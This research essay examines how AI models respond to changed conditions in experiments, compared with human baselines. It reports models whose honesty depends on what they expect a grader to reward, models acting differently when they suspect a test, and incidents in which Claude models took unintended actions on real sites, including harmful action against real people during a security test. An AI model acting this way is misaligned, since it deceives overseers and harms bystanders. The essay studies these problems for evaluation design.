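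An ordinary test could have ranked the two stages in the wrong order. If both believed that the grader rewards honesty, the later stage would look more honest, with 9% broken promises compared with 24% for the earlier one. Changing that belief shows that the later stage's honesty depends much more than the earlier stage's on what it expects the grader to reward.

Both sets of documents reduced broken promises to well below the original rate at the early stage, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two sets largely removes this shared effect, but it can't rule out every difference between the documents. The results don't show how often the released o3, which did have safety training, would break a promise.

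### When a model recognizes a test

When a model recognizes a test, the context differs between evaluation and use, even though no one planned the difference. The model may still behave as it otherwise would. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes how often a model recognizes a test from how much the recognition changes its behavior. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of test recognition to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changes as a result, or whether the changes make the model look better or worse.

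That effect is hard to measure. Researchers could compare runs in which a model mentions a possible test with runs in which it doesn't, but the two groups would differ in other ways. In Järviniemi and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 expressed at least some suspicion in 69% of the transcripts they checked from one workplace and 2% of those from another. A scenario that seems artificial may also offer a stronger temptation, so researchers could mistake the effect of temptation for that of suspicion.

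Suspicion also makes the effects of the factors harder to measure. A goal conflict made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to suspect a test, at most about doubling the odds. Its measured effect therefore includes both the models' response to the conflict and their response to a situation that looks more like a test. If suspicion makes a model behave better, the test will underestimate how much a real conflict would increase misbehavior. The researchers considered estimating the effect of suspicion separately, but their data did not provide strong evidence either way.

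Changing only the model's belief that it is in a test would give a cleaner comparison. Højmark and colleagues point out that their training on invented documents could be adapted to other tendencies that are hard to measure because models recognize tests.

### Evidence from real use

Unintended behavior also occurs outside simulated settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier.

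The report is stronger evidence than a simulation that such actions can occur in practice, but it can't show how often they occur or what causes them. It describes cases that Anthropic found, and others may have gone unnoticed. To estimate how a restriction, for example, affects Claude's behavior, researchers would need comparable tasks without the restriction, including tasks where nothing went wrong. Some cases come from evaluations that reached real websites rather than from everyday use.

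Researchers can use an incident as the starting point for an experiment. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful action against real people who had no part in the AISI security test it was working on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently acted against them in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

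The model's statements about the situation therefore didn't reliably predict whether it would hold back. The investigators advise evaluators to treat harmful conduct in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. This advice is sensible because a model could cause real harm if it mistook a real situation for a simulated one. But the rate of harmful conduct in a simulation can't be assumed to match the rate in use, since the model may conclude that the situation is simulated more often in one setting than in the other.

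### Comparing models with people or with a standard

The main gap in these experiments is the lack of a human comparison group. Järviniemi and colleagues compared models across workplaces, and Højmark and colleagues compared copies of a model. Neither comparison shows how people would respond to the same changes. Wang and colleagues collected human data, but those data don't show this either. They asked 199 people to rank the six possible actions in each of four scenarios from most to least acceptable. The actions that the researchers had labeled acceptable had an average rank of 2.44, and those labeled harmful had an average rank of 4.50. Complete agreement with the labels would have given 2 and 5, and random answers 3.5 for both.

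This survey is reasonable evidence that people shared the researchers' view of which actions were harmful. But participants judged the actions without having to choose one under pressure, and they did not face versions with different stakes or feedback. The survey therefore provides neither a human baseline nor a human treatment effect.

Without those figures, we can't conclude that a model reacts to a threat more strongly than people do, or in the opposite direction, since an employee who fears dismissal may also hide a mistake. If a model behaves better when it is responsible for the outcome, we also can't conclude that it is human-like, even if the change seems like a natural human reaction.

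Researchers could test the effect of some factors on people, for example by giving them the same inbox and telling half of them that a manager will review their emails. Other factors have no close human equivalent, since losing a job is different from deletion, and employees don't normally write out their reasoning for a supervisor to read.

A reasonable reply is that a safety test needs a standard of acceptable conduct rather than a human average. If 20% of employees would hide an error to keep their jobs, a model that does so in 20% of runs matches them but is still unsafe. A standard can also specify how a model should respond to change. Under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, it should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being observed. Many people would fail that test, so a model should not aim to match them.

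The reply is right about judging whether conduct is acceptable, which the experiments can test without a human comparison group. They still have to vary the situation, because a low rate of misconduct in one version doesn't establish that the model would meet the standard in another. They also have to report the rate along with the effect of the change. A model that hides every error with or without a threat has a treatment effect of zero, but it is less safe than one whose rate rises from 0% to 5% under the threat.

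However, a model's behavior should sometimes change with the situation. It should act differently when its instructions tell it to consult people, and it may be right to ask for clarification when its instructions conflict. Whether the Claude models failed in the chip-purchase workplace depends on which response counts as correct, so researchers need to decide the target response for each factor before they score the results. Even if a model met those targets, that would be no evidence that it can stand in for employees in a study of how people respond to threats or oversight.

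## Experiments on the models themselves: training stages and internal representations

Comparing models with people can show that the two respond differently, but it doesn't explain why. Some researchers have therefore compared versions of the same model from different points in its training. Others have examined or altered a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt.

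### Before and after post-training

A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continuing with training on preferences or rewards. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models at these three stages in seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven games with 84 payoff settings. The prompt always gave a 99% chance of another round.

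In the public-goods game, each player either keeps one point or puts it in a shared pool. For each point contributed, every player receives between 0.4 and 0.8 points, depending on the setting. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more in the current round by keeping the point. The difference is 0.2 points when the return is 0.8 and 0.6 points when the return is 0.4.

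| Training stage | Contributions at a return of 0.8 | Contributions at a return of 0.4 | Fitted drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.8% | 57.2% | 2.9 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43.2% | 33.7% | 9.8 points |
| After preference or reward training | 42.2% | 31.4% | 10.5 points |

The fitted drop comes from a straight line through four returns, so it differs slightly from the gap between the two columns. These rates are for players who saw up to 40 past rounds. Post-training lowered contributions and made them more sensitive to the payoff. The lower starting level doesn't explain the greater sensitivity, because the odds of contributing fell by a factor of about 1.1 in the base models and 1.5 to 1.6 in the post-trained models.

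Training doesn't always change a model's default behavior and its response to changed conditions together. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of volunteers by about 29 points, but the drop as volunteering became more expensive was nearly the same before (9.8 points) and after (10.2 points). In the assurance game, where a project pays off only if enough players join, supervised fine-tuning lowered participation by only about 10 points on average, but the fitted drop rose from zero to 7.7 points.

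Liu and colleagues also varied how many past rounds the players could see. Across the six two-action games, showing 40 rounds instead of two lowered cooperation on average by about 1 point in base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after preference or reward training. At both later stages, cooperation fell in all seven families, and in six of them it fell more than in the base model. The extra fall after supervised fine-tuning is less certain than these counts suggest, because its 95% interval only just excludes zero.

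For one model family, the researchers tested seven training stages. A late stage, which trained the model to follow instructions, raised cooperation whether the model saw no past rounds, two or 40. But after this stage, a longer history still reduced cooperation more than it did in the base model. A tester who measured only the cooperation rate could have concluded that this stage had reversed the effects of earlier training.

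Because each model played against copies of itself, a small tendency to retaliate could have grown over 200 rounds. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave different versions of the models the same records of past play and asked for a single decision. In a game about sharing a limited resource, models showed more restraint when told that play would probably continue than when told that this was the last round. The difference was 6 points in base models, 14 after supervised fine-tuning and 25 after further training. In the public-goods game, being told that play would probably continue raised contributions by 2.5 points after supervised fine-tuning and lowered them by 3.9 after further training. Results varied so much between model families that both of these smaller effects could be due to chance.

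The study has no matched human arm, so it can't show which stage responds most like people. The human experiments it cites don't settle this either. One found no detectable response to the return in a single public-goods decision. Another found the most cooperation when people saw an intermediate number of past encounters, but the maximum was four. The traveler's dilemma offers a clearer human benchmark, because people claim less when the penalty is larger. The models' average claims moved by about 2 points or less on a 100-point scale at every stage. However, the largest penalty they faced was about a third of the range of claims, while in Goeree and Holt's experiment it was one and a half times the range.

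### Which stage predicts people better

Two other studies compared training stages with human data, but they measured how well models predict people's choices rather than how they respond to an intervention. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how much probability each model assigned to the responses of 208,021 participants in hundreds of behavioral experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But the difference grew across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

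Whether post-training helps a model predict people depends on the task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The post-trained model usually did better in one-shot games and choices between lotteries. It also did better in the first round of the longer games, before there was any history to react to.

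The base models' advantage therefore appeared only when people were reacting to earlier play. In *CoopShift*, post-trained models reacted more strongly to a longer history, but that doesn't necessarily make their reactions more human. In the St. Petersburg study, instruction tuning also changed the bids without reliably making the responses more human.

### A representation that did not control choices

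After losing money, people take more risk in some experiments and less in others. The economist Alex Imas attributed the difference to whether the loss is final. When an investor's shares fall, she has a paper loss that she might still win back. The loss is realized when she sells. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one, a pattern called the realization effect.

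Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked models how much they would bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, after various paper and realized outcomes. The models bet more after larger realized losses, whereas people bet less after a realized loss. This is only weak evidence that the models reverse the human effect, because they compared large realized losses with a small one, while the realization effect is the difference between bets after realized losses and bets after paper losses. Walsh and Barkett also took the human pattern from earlier studies.

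They then looked inside Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or closed. They averaged the activations at the model's 18th layer for each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other:

v = (average for realized outcomes) − (average for paper outcomes)

The activations' position along this direction also separated realized from paper outcomes in new prompts, so the model represented the distinction. To test whether the model used it, Walsh and Barkett added multiples of v to the activations while the model chose a bet. If v controlled the choice, adding and subtracting it should move bets in opposite directions. Adding it raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, but subtracting it also raised the average, by 12 francs. The median change was zero every time.

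The method may partly explain the failure. In a separate check, adding a similar direction raised the share of scenarios that the model labeled "realized" only from 14% to 20%. An intervention that barely changes how the model classifies a loss is unlikely to change its bets. The experiment also tested only one direction in one small model, so a different representation might control the choice. Still, it shows that researchers who find a representation of a condition inside a model also need to test whether the model's behavior responds to that condition.

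### Shifting fairness by prompt and by activation

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the US Federal Reserve, had more success in changing choices by intervening on models' internals. It gave ten open models a version of the dictator game in which the model offers another player a share of a pot and keeps everything if the other player refuses. A purely selfish player would therefore offer nothing, but most models offered close to half.

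The researchers described these choices with a standard formula for dislike of inequality:

value of an offer = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

Here α measures how much the proposer dislikes getting more than the other player, and β measures how much it dislikes getting less. Keeping everything is worth 1 − α and an equal split is worth 1/2, so a proposer prefers the equal split when α is above 1/2. Eight of the models had estimated α values between about 1.5 and 3.7. The human values, from an analysis of many earlier experiments, are just below 1/2 for both α and β.

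The models' apparent fairness depended heavily on the prompt. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% when it advised the proposer and about 44% when it played the proposer. When the researchers described the same payoffs as a currency trade, offers moved toward zero, reaching zero for both Llama 4 models. Describing a person for the model to play had much less effect, explaining less than 6% of the variation in offers for every model except Gemma 3, where it explained about two thirds.

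Cook and colleagues measured the difference in activations between prompts that called the model a "rationally optimizing agent" and otherwise identical prompts that called it a "fair and equitable agent". They then added multiples of this difference to the model's activations as it played, which moved its offers toward zero in one direction and toward half in the other. The prompts were about currency trading, but the method also worked in the ordinary dictator game, which suggests that the difference captured more than a particular wording.

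Only this direction had a clear effect on choices, perhaps because it came from instructions about how to behave, while Walsh and Barkett's came from descriptions of a situation. The studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, which could explain the difference too.

A researcher could probably adjust a model until its average offer equals the human average, but this would only be another baseline match. Cook and colleagues did not test whether an adjusted model responds as people do when, for example, refusal leaves both players with nothing. People share less with more distant or anonymous partners, so the shift under the currency description might be in the human direction, but no people played that version.

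### Do models retrieve textbook solutions?

Teo's theory of textbook solutions offers one explanation for many of these differences. It holds that a model retrieves the solution from text it was trained on, while a person adds a systematic deviation δ:

human choice = textbook solution + δ

model choice = textbook solution

If this is right, models will fail to reproduce every human response that comes from δ. In the traveler's dilemma, for instance, a model would claim the minimum whatever the penalty, while people's claims vary with it.

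Teo predicts that models will show no systematic deviation in well-known games unless the prompt invites one. In an unfamiliar game, models should deviate, but in a different pattern from people. People's choices should depend on earlier rounds even after accounting for the state of the game, but models' choices should not. Rewording a game should affect models more than people. Teo also predicts that people will deviate more against a named opponent than against an anonymous group, by at least half a standard deviation.

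Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models' predictions in one-shot games were closer to the Nash equilibrium than base models' predictions. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to defect.

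But GPT-4o cooperated in 97% of its first moves in the same game, compared with 30% for people, so it was much further from the textbook solution than people were. Teo's own table of earlier studies also lists models as fairer and more cooperative than people in many games where the textbook solution is to be selfish.

The predictions about history also fit the evidence poorly. In Mei and colleagues' study, GPT-4 switched to defecting after its partner defected. In *CoopShift*, post-trained models contributed about 35% of the time in a public-goods round that the prompt described as the last, although keeping the point always earns more. When play would probably continue, showing the models past records lowered contributions by 16 to 22 percentage points. The effect was also negative in the last round, but it varied too much between model families to be certain.

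The differences between training stages are even harder to reconcile with this account. The base and post-trained versions of a model were trained on largely the same textbooks, so retrieval alone can't explain why they play differently. Post-training would have to change what the model retrieves or how it uses that material.

Models may also retrieve findings about human behavior rather than the textbook solution. Asked to explain an offer of 40% in the dictator game, Microsoft's Phi 4 cited research showing that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That finding comes from the ultimatum game, where a refusal costs the proposer money. The model appears to have recalled it and applied it to the wrong game. A model that works this way could match human behavior in the standard version of a famous experiment but fail to adjust when the rules change.

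Teo allows more than one kind of textbook solution, so a fair test would require choosing one for each game before collecting the models' answers.

### Training on human choices

If ordinary post-training makes models less like people, training on human choices might have the opposite effect. Binz and many of the same collaborators built Centaur by further training a Llama model on the choices of roughly 60,000 people in psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024 preprint, published in *Nature* in 2025) reports that the model predicted human choices better than models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. In their later study, Binz and colleagues found that this training also improved predictions on tasks it had not covered, by 0.28 standard deviations on average.

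These scores measure how well Centaur predicts a person's next choice from that person's earlier choices. A model can do this well without being able to behave like the person. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 90% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time, but if it plays alone, with its own earlier choices as input, it will never switch.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicted people's choices well in tasks from its training data, but when it generated its own choices, it did not reproduce the effects the tasks were designed to measure. In one task, the option that gives the highest reward changes without warning. Another, the horizon task, varies how many choices remain, which affects how much people explore unfamiliar options. In a card-sorting task, Centaur also kept following outdated rules more often than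 people did.

The original preprint reports more favorable results on the horizon task, where Centaur performed about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. Both findings could be correct if Centaur matches people's overall level of exploration but does not adjust it as they do when the number of remaining choices changes.

Training on human choices also made little difference when Schröder and colleagues reworded moral scenarios. Ratings from Centaur, which was trained on such choices, changed only slightly more than those from an ordinary Llama model.

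Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behavior without proposing any mechanism of thought, and could fit almost any data that has regular patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur reproduces the mix of strategies people use in a two-stage learning task, although one of these strategies involves planning and Centaur has no explicit mechanism for it. A researcher who only wants to predict behavior can accept a model without a known mechanism. But the objection matters when the model is applied to new interventions, because a known mechanism would give some reason to expect the model to keep matching human behavior.

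### Human examples in the prompt

An easier remedy is to show the model what a particular person did and ask it to continue. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) tried this in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, using GPT-4o and two Claude models in an auction experiment. In each of 60 rounds, a seller sets a minimum price from 0 to 100 for an auction with one, four, seven or ten bidders. In theory, the best minimum price does not depend on the number of bidders.

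People nevertheless raised their minimum price as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders. Without examples, the models matched the direction of this response only up to four bidders, after which their minimum price stayed between 20 and 26.

The researchers then showed each model a person's first 30 rounds and asked it to continue in the same way. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the shares of human and model prices at or below any given value, fell from 0.62 to 0.31. The models' prices became much more like people's, although they remained less varied.

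This score ignores which price goes with which number of bidders. Suppose one bidder and ten bidders come up equally often, and a person sets a price of 10 with one and 40 with ten, while a model does the reverse. The distance is zero because the two sets of prices are identical, even though the responses are opposite. Feng and colleagues don't report whether the examples corrected the flat response beyond four bidders. This is worth checking because Li and Ji's prompt with human examples worsened most of the predicted effects.

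### Fine-tuning toward a chosen preference

Lu and colleagues chose a preference, calculated what an agent with that preference would do, and trained GPT-4o on the answers. They were not trying to make the model resemble people. One of their stated aims was incentive sensitivity, meaning that the model should adapt appropriately when payoffs change.

The first comparison was between GPT-4o and 112 people from an earlier experiment that used the same payoffs. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other responds. As the payoffs became more favorable to cooperation, the share of people who responded to cooperation by cooperating rose from 15% to 50%. GPT-4o's share rose only from 90% to 98%, partly because it had little room to rise. In the ultimatum game, however, GPT-4o's response was in the same direction as people's and about three times as large. As an unequal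 offer dropped from 40 points to 15, the share of people who accepted it fell from 96% to 81%, while GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 54%.

Describing a preference in the prompt did not make the model respond to payoffs as that preference requires, so Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the model, each on 400 examples from the sequential prisoner's dilemma. The "rational" version was meant to maximize its own expected payoff. The "moral" version was meant to give equal weight to its own payoff and the payoff it would get if everyone followed the same strategy.

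The moral version responded to payoffs as intended when mutual cooperation did not give the highest average payoff. If both players cooperate, each gets R. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. When the first player cooperates and the second defects, a player who is equally likely to have either role averages (T + S)/2. With T = 90, S = 10 and R = 45, this average is 50, which is higher than the 45 from mutual cooperation. At these payoffs, the moral version answered cooperation with cooperation in only 32% of sessions. It did so in every session in the other five settings, where mutual cooperation gives the higher average.

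The rational version was less successful. It always defected when it moved second, as it should, but it also always cooperated when it moved first. With a mutual-defection payoff of 15 and the other payoffs as above, its stated beliefs implied a 50% chance that the other player would cooperate after cooperation and a 47% chance after defection. Under those beliefs, the expected payoff was 0.50 × 45 + 0.50 × 10 = 27.5 points for cooperating and 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15 = 50.3 for defecting.

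Its responses were worse in games outside the training data. In the trust game, a player who maximizes payoffs should never return money. Lu and colleagues' results include three pairs of settings in which the reward for keeping the money rises from 80 to 90 points while the investor's payoff falls from 20 to 10. People returned money less often after this change in all three pairs. The rational version returned it much more often:

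| Payoff to each player if the money is returned | People | Rational version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% → 18% | 40% → 82% |
| 60 | 35% → 25% | 24% → 66% |
| 70 | 51% → 40% | 36% → 82% |

In the ultimatum game, the rational version always rejected an offer of 15 points, although rejecting it left the model with 10. Fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to some payoffs, but sometimes in a direction that matched neither people nor the preference it was supposed to learn.

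## Designing a test of responses

Lu and colleagues could tell that their "rational" model had failed in the trust game because they had worked out how a payoff-maximizing player would act. Any test of responses needs a target response that is defined in advance.

### Choosing the target

The target can be the human response, a standard of good conduct, or no change in behavior, depending on what the model is for. For example, some people admit fewer mistakes when nobody will check their work. A model simulating a study participant should reproduce that change, but an assistant that did so would be unsafe.

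Psychology offers other cases where copying people would be a fault. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, lists rough human figures, drawn from varied studies, for several famous effects, including these three:

| Change | Human response | Target for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else gives the same obviously wrong answer | People follow the group about 37% of the time | Never follow |
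| Money has already gone into a failing project | People continue about 35 points more often | No change |
| Some recipients belong to one's own group, formed for a trivial reason | One's own group gets more, by about 35% of the total | No change |

### Choosing the interventions

An agent's intended use should determine what a test varies. Deadlines and oversight matter more than the wording of a trolley problem if the agent will keep a company's accounts.

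A test needs to apply each intervention at several strengths because the response can change direction as the strength increases. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) asked GPT-4o mini whether it would buy groceries at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. Its purchases first rose with the price and then fell. A test with only two prices could have shown either a rise or a fall, depending on which two the researchers picked.

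Factors also need testing in combination. Suppose a bookkeeping agent discovers its own mistake, and these invented figures show how often it fails to record it:

| | Relaxed deadline | Tight deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manager checks the records | 5% | 5% |
| Nobody checks | 5% | 35% |

A tester who starts from the top left and changes one factor at a time will see no effect from either, because the problem appears only when both change. The interaction is (35 − 5) − (5 − 5) = 30 points. A factorial design can detect it because it runs every combination.

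Bose found a large interaction between two prompt additions in the open model gpt-oss-120b. The framing effect here is the share of safe choices when a question is about gains minus the share when it is about losses. It was 2 points with a plain prompt, 62 points when the prompt named the experiment, and 4 points when the prompt instead described the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing. If the two additions worked independently, using both would give an effect of about 64 points, but the result was −32.

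Five factors with two settings each make 2⁵ = 32 versions. With more factors, testers can choose each setting at random for every run, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, and still estimate how pairs of factors interact.

Crossing factors also separates the effects of changes that would otherwise occur together. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that used Chinese prompts for simulated Chinese participants and English prompts for simulated Americans. Any difference between the two groups could come from the language or the nationality. Testing each nationality in both languages would separate the two effects.

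Finally, the test needs one change that should affect the model's response and one that should not. If the model is supposed to act the same with or without oversight, a model that ignores everything in the prompt will pass. Removing the mistake from the accounts exposes such a model, because there should then be nothing to record. Changing the company's name should make no difference. If the name affects the result as much as oversight does, the model may only be reacting to the change in wording, not to oversight.

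### Running the human arm

Researchers should randomly assign people to the same versions that the model faces, with the same instructions and answer format. Both arms should run in the same weeks, since opinions and prices change.

Published results are a poor substitute for new human data, partly because human effects vary between studies. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) lists results from a purchasing experiment that other researchers repeated at two sites. One fitted effect was 0.85 in the original, 0.22 in South Carolina and 0.69 in Michigan. A model with an effect of 0.25 would look far too weak compared with the original result but about right compared with the South Carolina result.

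People and models can receive different information even when the questions are identical. Gui and Toubia's participants each answered questions about 40 products with randomly drawn prices, so they could notice that some prices were strange. The model answered each question in a separate conversation. Researchers could remove this difference by asking each person one question, or by asking the model all 40 in one conversation. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, recommend asking a model a series of questions one at a time and keeping the earlier exchanges in the conversation. When they put all the questions in a single prompt, two small models made less consistent choices, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were unaffected.

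Some conditions have no equivalent for a model. Wang and colleagues advise giving models the same payment rule as people, although models can't be paid. This matches the wording but not the incentive. A better solution is to split the human arm, paying half the participants and asking the other half to imagine the payment. The second group is the fair comparison for the model. The difference between the two groups measures the effect of real payment, and if it is large, the model's answers can't stand in for those of paid participants.

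Researchers can't impose some consequences on participants, such as dismissal from their jobs, but they can give people and a model the same story about an employee who faces dismissal. The results then apply to choices in a story, which may differ from what people do at work.

Fatigue is easier to handle because researchers can randomize the order of questions and check whether the human effect changes during the session. If it does, they can compare the model's answers with people's early answers. Telling the model that it is tired would add another intervention, and the model might not respond to it as people respond to being tired.

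*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires evaluators to state how long people had and what resources they could use. It also covers incentives and signs of poor motivation. Unmotivated people make the model look too strong by comparison in a capability test. In a test of responses, people who don't read the instructions will barely react to the intervention, so a model that reacts by the right amount may seem to overreact.

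### When one change in a prompt changes several things

A person in an experiment has a past and a usual grocery store before seeing any price, but a simulated customer has only the details stated in the prompt, and the model fills in the rest. Gui and Toubia showed that the details the model fills in can depend on the intervention.

GPT-4o mini was asked to supply missing details about the 40 products. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a rival product, and a later expiry date. These links are plausible in real shopping, where an expensive store tends to charge more for everything, but an experiment on price is supposed to hold everything else constant.

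An invented example shows how a model's assumption about a rival's price can distort the measured effect. Suppose a customer has a 50% chance of buying a product when it and its rival both cost $5. Each extra dollar on the product lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, and each extra dollar on the rival raises it by 8. If only the product's price rises to $7, the chance falls to 30%. But if the model assumes that the rival now costs $7 too, the chance is 50 − 20 + 16 = 46%. The researcher changed one number in the prompt and measured an effect of −4 points instead of −20. If each extra dollar on the rival raised the chance by 12 points instead of 8, the measured effect would be +4, and the price increase would seem to make the customer more likely to buy.

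Gui and Toubia compared the model with 991 people, whose purchases fell steadily as prices rose. The model's purchases rose and then fell, even without the price of zero. Shifting assumptions are a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't prove that these particular assumptions produced the curve.

They trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. A prompt that gives a price of $7 can be read as a question about what customers do when they happen to find that price, or about what they do when someone sets it, which is Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. The two questions have different answers, so no model, however capable, can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

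One remedy is to specify more details in the prompt. Adding background traits such as age and income improved the results without fully correcting them. But stating the rival's price made it decisive. With a rival at $8.26, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola at that price or less and never at a higher price, while real shoppers often don't check the rival's price. Psychologists call this undue attention to whatever a question mentions "focalism".

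Adding more detail about a person can make a simulation of them worse. In one test, the average error in purchase probability was 0.225 with 14 background traits. It fell to 0.097 when the researchers added a measure of how freely the person spends money, then rose to about 0.20 as they added ten more traits.

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is unblinding, which means telling the model about the experiment. In their prompt, they explained that the price was drawn at random and gave the range. This reduced the error by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still too large for most uses.

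*From Prompts to Constructs* warns that unblinding a model by explaining the experiment may also change the psychological process the experiment is meant to simulate. Besides unblinding the model, Gui and Toubia's new prompt changed its role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior, so some of the improvement may come from the switch to forecasting.

Kong and colleagues found evidence that the explanation can help without that switch. They kept GPT-4o in the role of customer and added a description of the experiment, and its purchases then fell steadily as the price rose. But a description was not enough in a crowdfunding game. Among people, good projects that offered a refund bonus got funding more often when their inventors had chosen to offer it than when the bonus was random. GPT-4o showed the reverse with or without the description. Its results matched the human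 direction only when the researchers told it to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities, and compare expected payoffs. Such guidance may supply the response that the test is supposed to measure.

Fine-tuning on human answers reduced the error most. On product types outside the training data, GPT-4o mini's error fell to 0.134, or 0.113 with unblinding in both training and testing. But researchers first need human data from a similar experiment.

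Unblinding is unsuitable for most alignment tests because it tells the model it is being tested. Testers can instead state the important details the same way in every version, then check whether the model's other assumptions have changed.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, offer a way to check for this problem, which they call user drift. For example, a simulated 30-year-old man may become a serious athlete when a health coach speaks technically, and a less active person when the coach speaks generally. To detect drift, they ask the simulated people after each version of the intervention about traits it can't change, such as race or citizenship. They measure drift by adding up the absolute differences between the two versions in the share of people giving each answer, then halving the total. If 50% of simulated people are Democrats, 30% Republicans and 20%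 independents in one version, and 70%, 20% and 10% in the other, the drift is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Chance alone will usually put the measure a little above zero.

The study found substantial drift in most of the models it tested. Specifying general traits such as income and education sometimes increased the drift. Adding answers to questions closely related to the intervention often reduced it, and the measured effects eventually stabilized. A stable effect may still be inaccurate, and the study had no human arm to check against.

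### When the model knows the experiment

To see how much a model's knowledge of a famous experiment affects its answers, Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment or presented the task as routine, and whether the task was the textbook version or a new one with the same structure. Bose also varied whether the prompt described the model as agreeable, disagreeable or neither. The released data contain 41,904 trials.

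In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant compares the lengths of lines after several others have given the same wrong answer. The new version used strings of symbols instead of lines. With no personality in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b followed the group at these rates:

| | Textbook task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Routine prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt names the experiment | 83% | 39% |

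A tester could have reported either no conformity or far more than the human 37%, depending on the prompt. The model often gave the correct answer before following the group, so it hadn't simply misjudged the lines. Naming the experiment may have led the model to recall the human result or worked as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests giving the experiment the wrong name to separate these explanations, but hasn't yet run that test.

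Two Llama models almost never conformed under the same conditions. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46% of textbook trials but only 4% of new ones. This suggests that the model was recalling the textbook version, although Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbols when answering alone.

New materials can change the task. In anchoring experiments, an arbitrary number shifts people's estimates roughly halfway toward it. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120b's estimates of real quantities, but the model's estimates of invented quantities almost matched it. For an invented quantity, though, that number was the only information the model had, so relying on it may be reasonable. The test should therefore give people the new materials too.

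Few studies compare models with people on new scenarios. Hullman and colleagues cite a review in which only one of 53 did. Researchers can also guard against memorization by using material from after the model's training cutoff, or a model with public training data. Or they can define a full set of scenarios, such as every combination of stakes and group size, and collect human data on a random sample. The measured accuracy then applies to the whole set, even if the model has memorized some of it, but not to scenarios outside it.

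Recall checks are useful but limited. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a check in which Claude Opus 4.7 was asked about 180 papers. The model reported recalling 14 of them, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the original, so it was probably not copying exact results. It could still remember the direction of an effect, which is often all that is scored in a comparison.

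For forecasts, researchers can also hide the intervention. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, had models predict differences between the groups in drug trials, with and without information about the treatment. The measure was

skill = 1 − (mean squared error with the treatment shown)/(mean squared error with it hidden)

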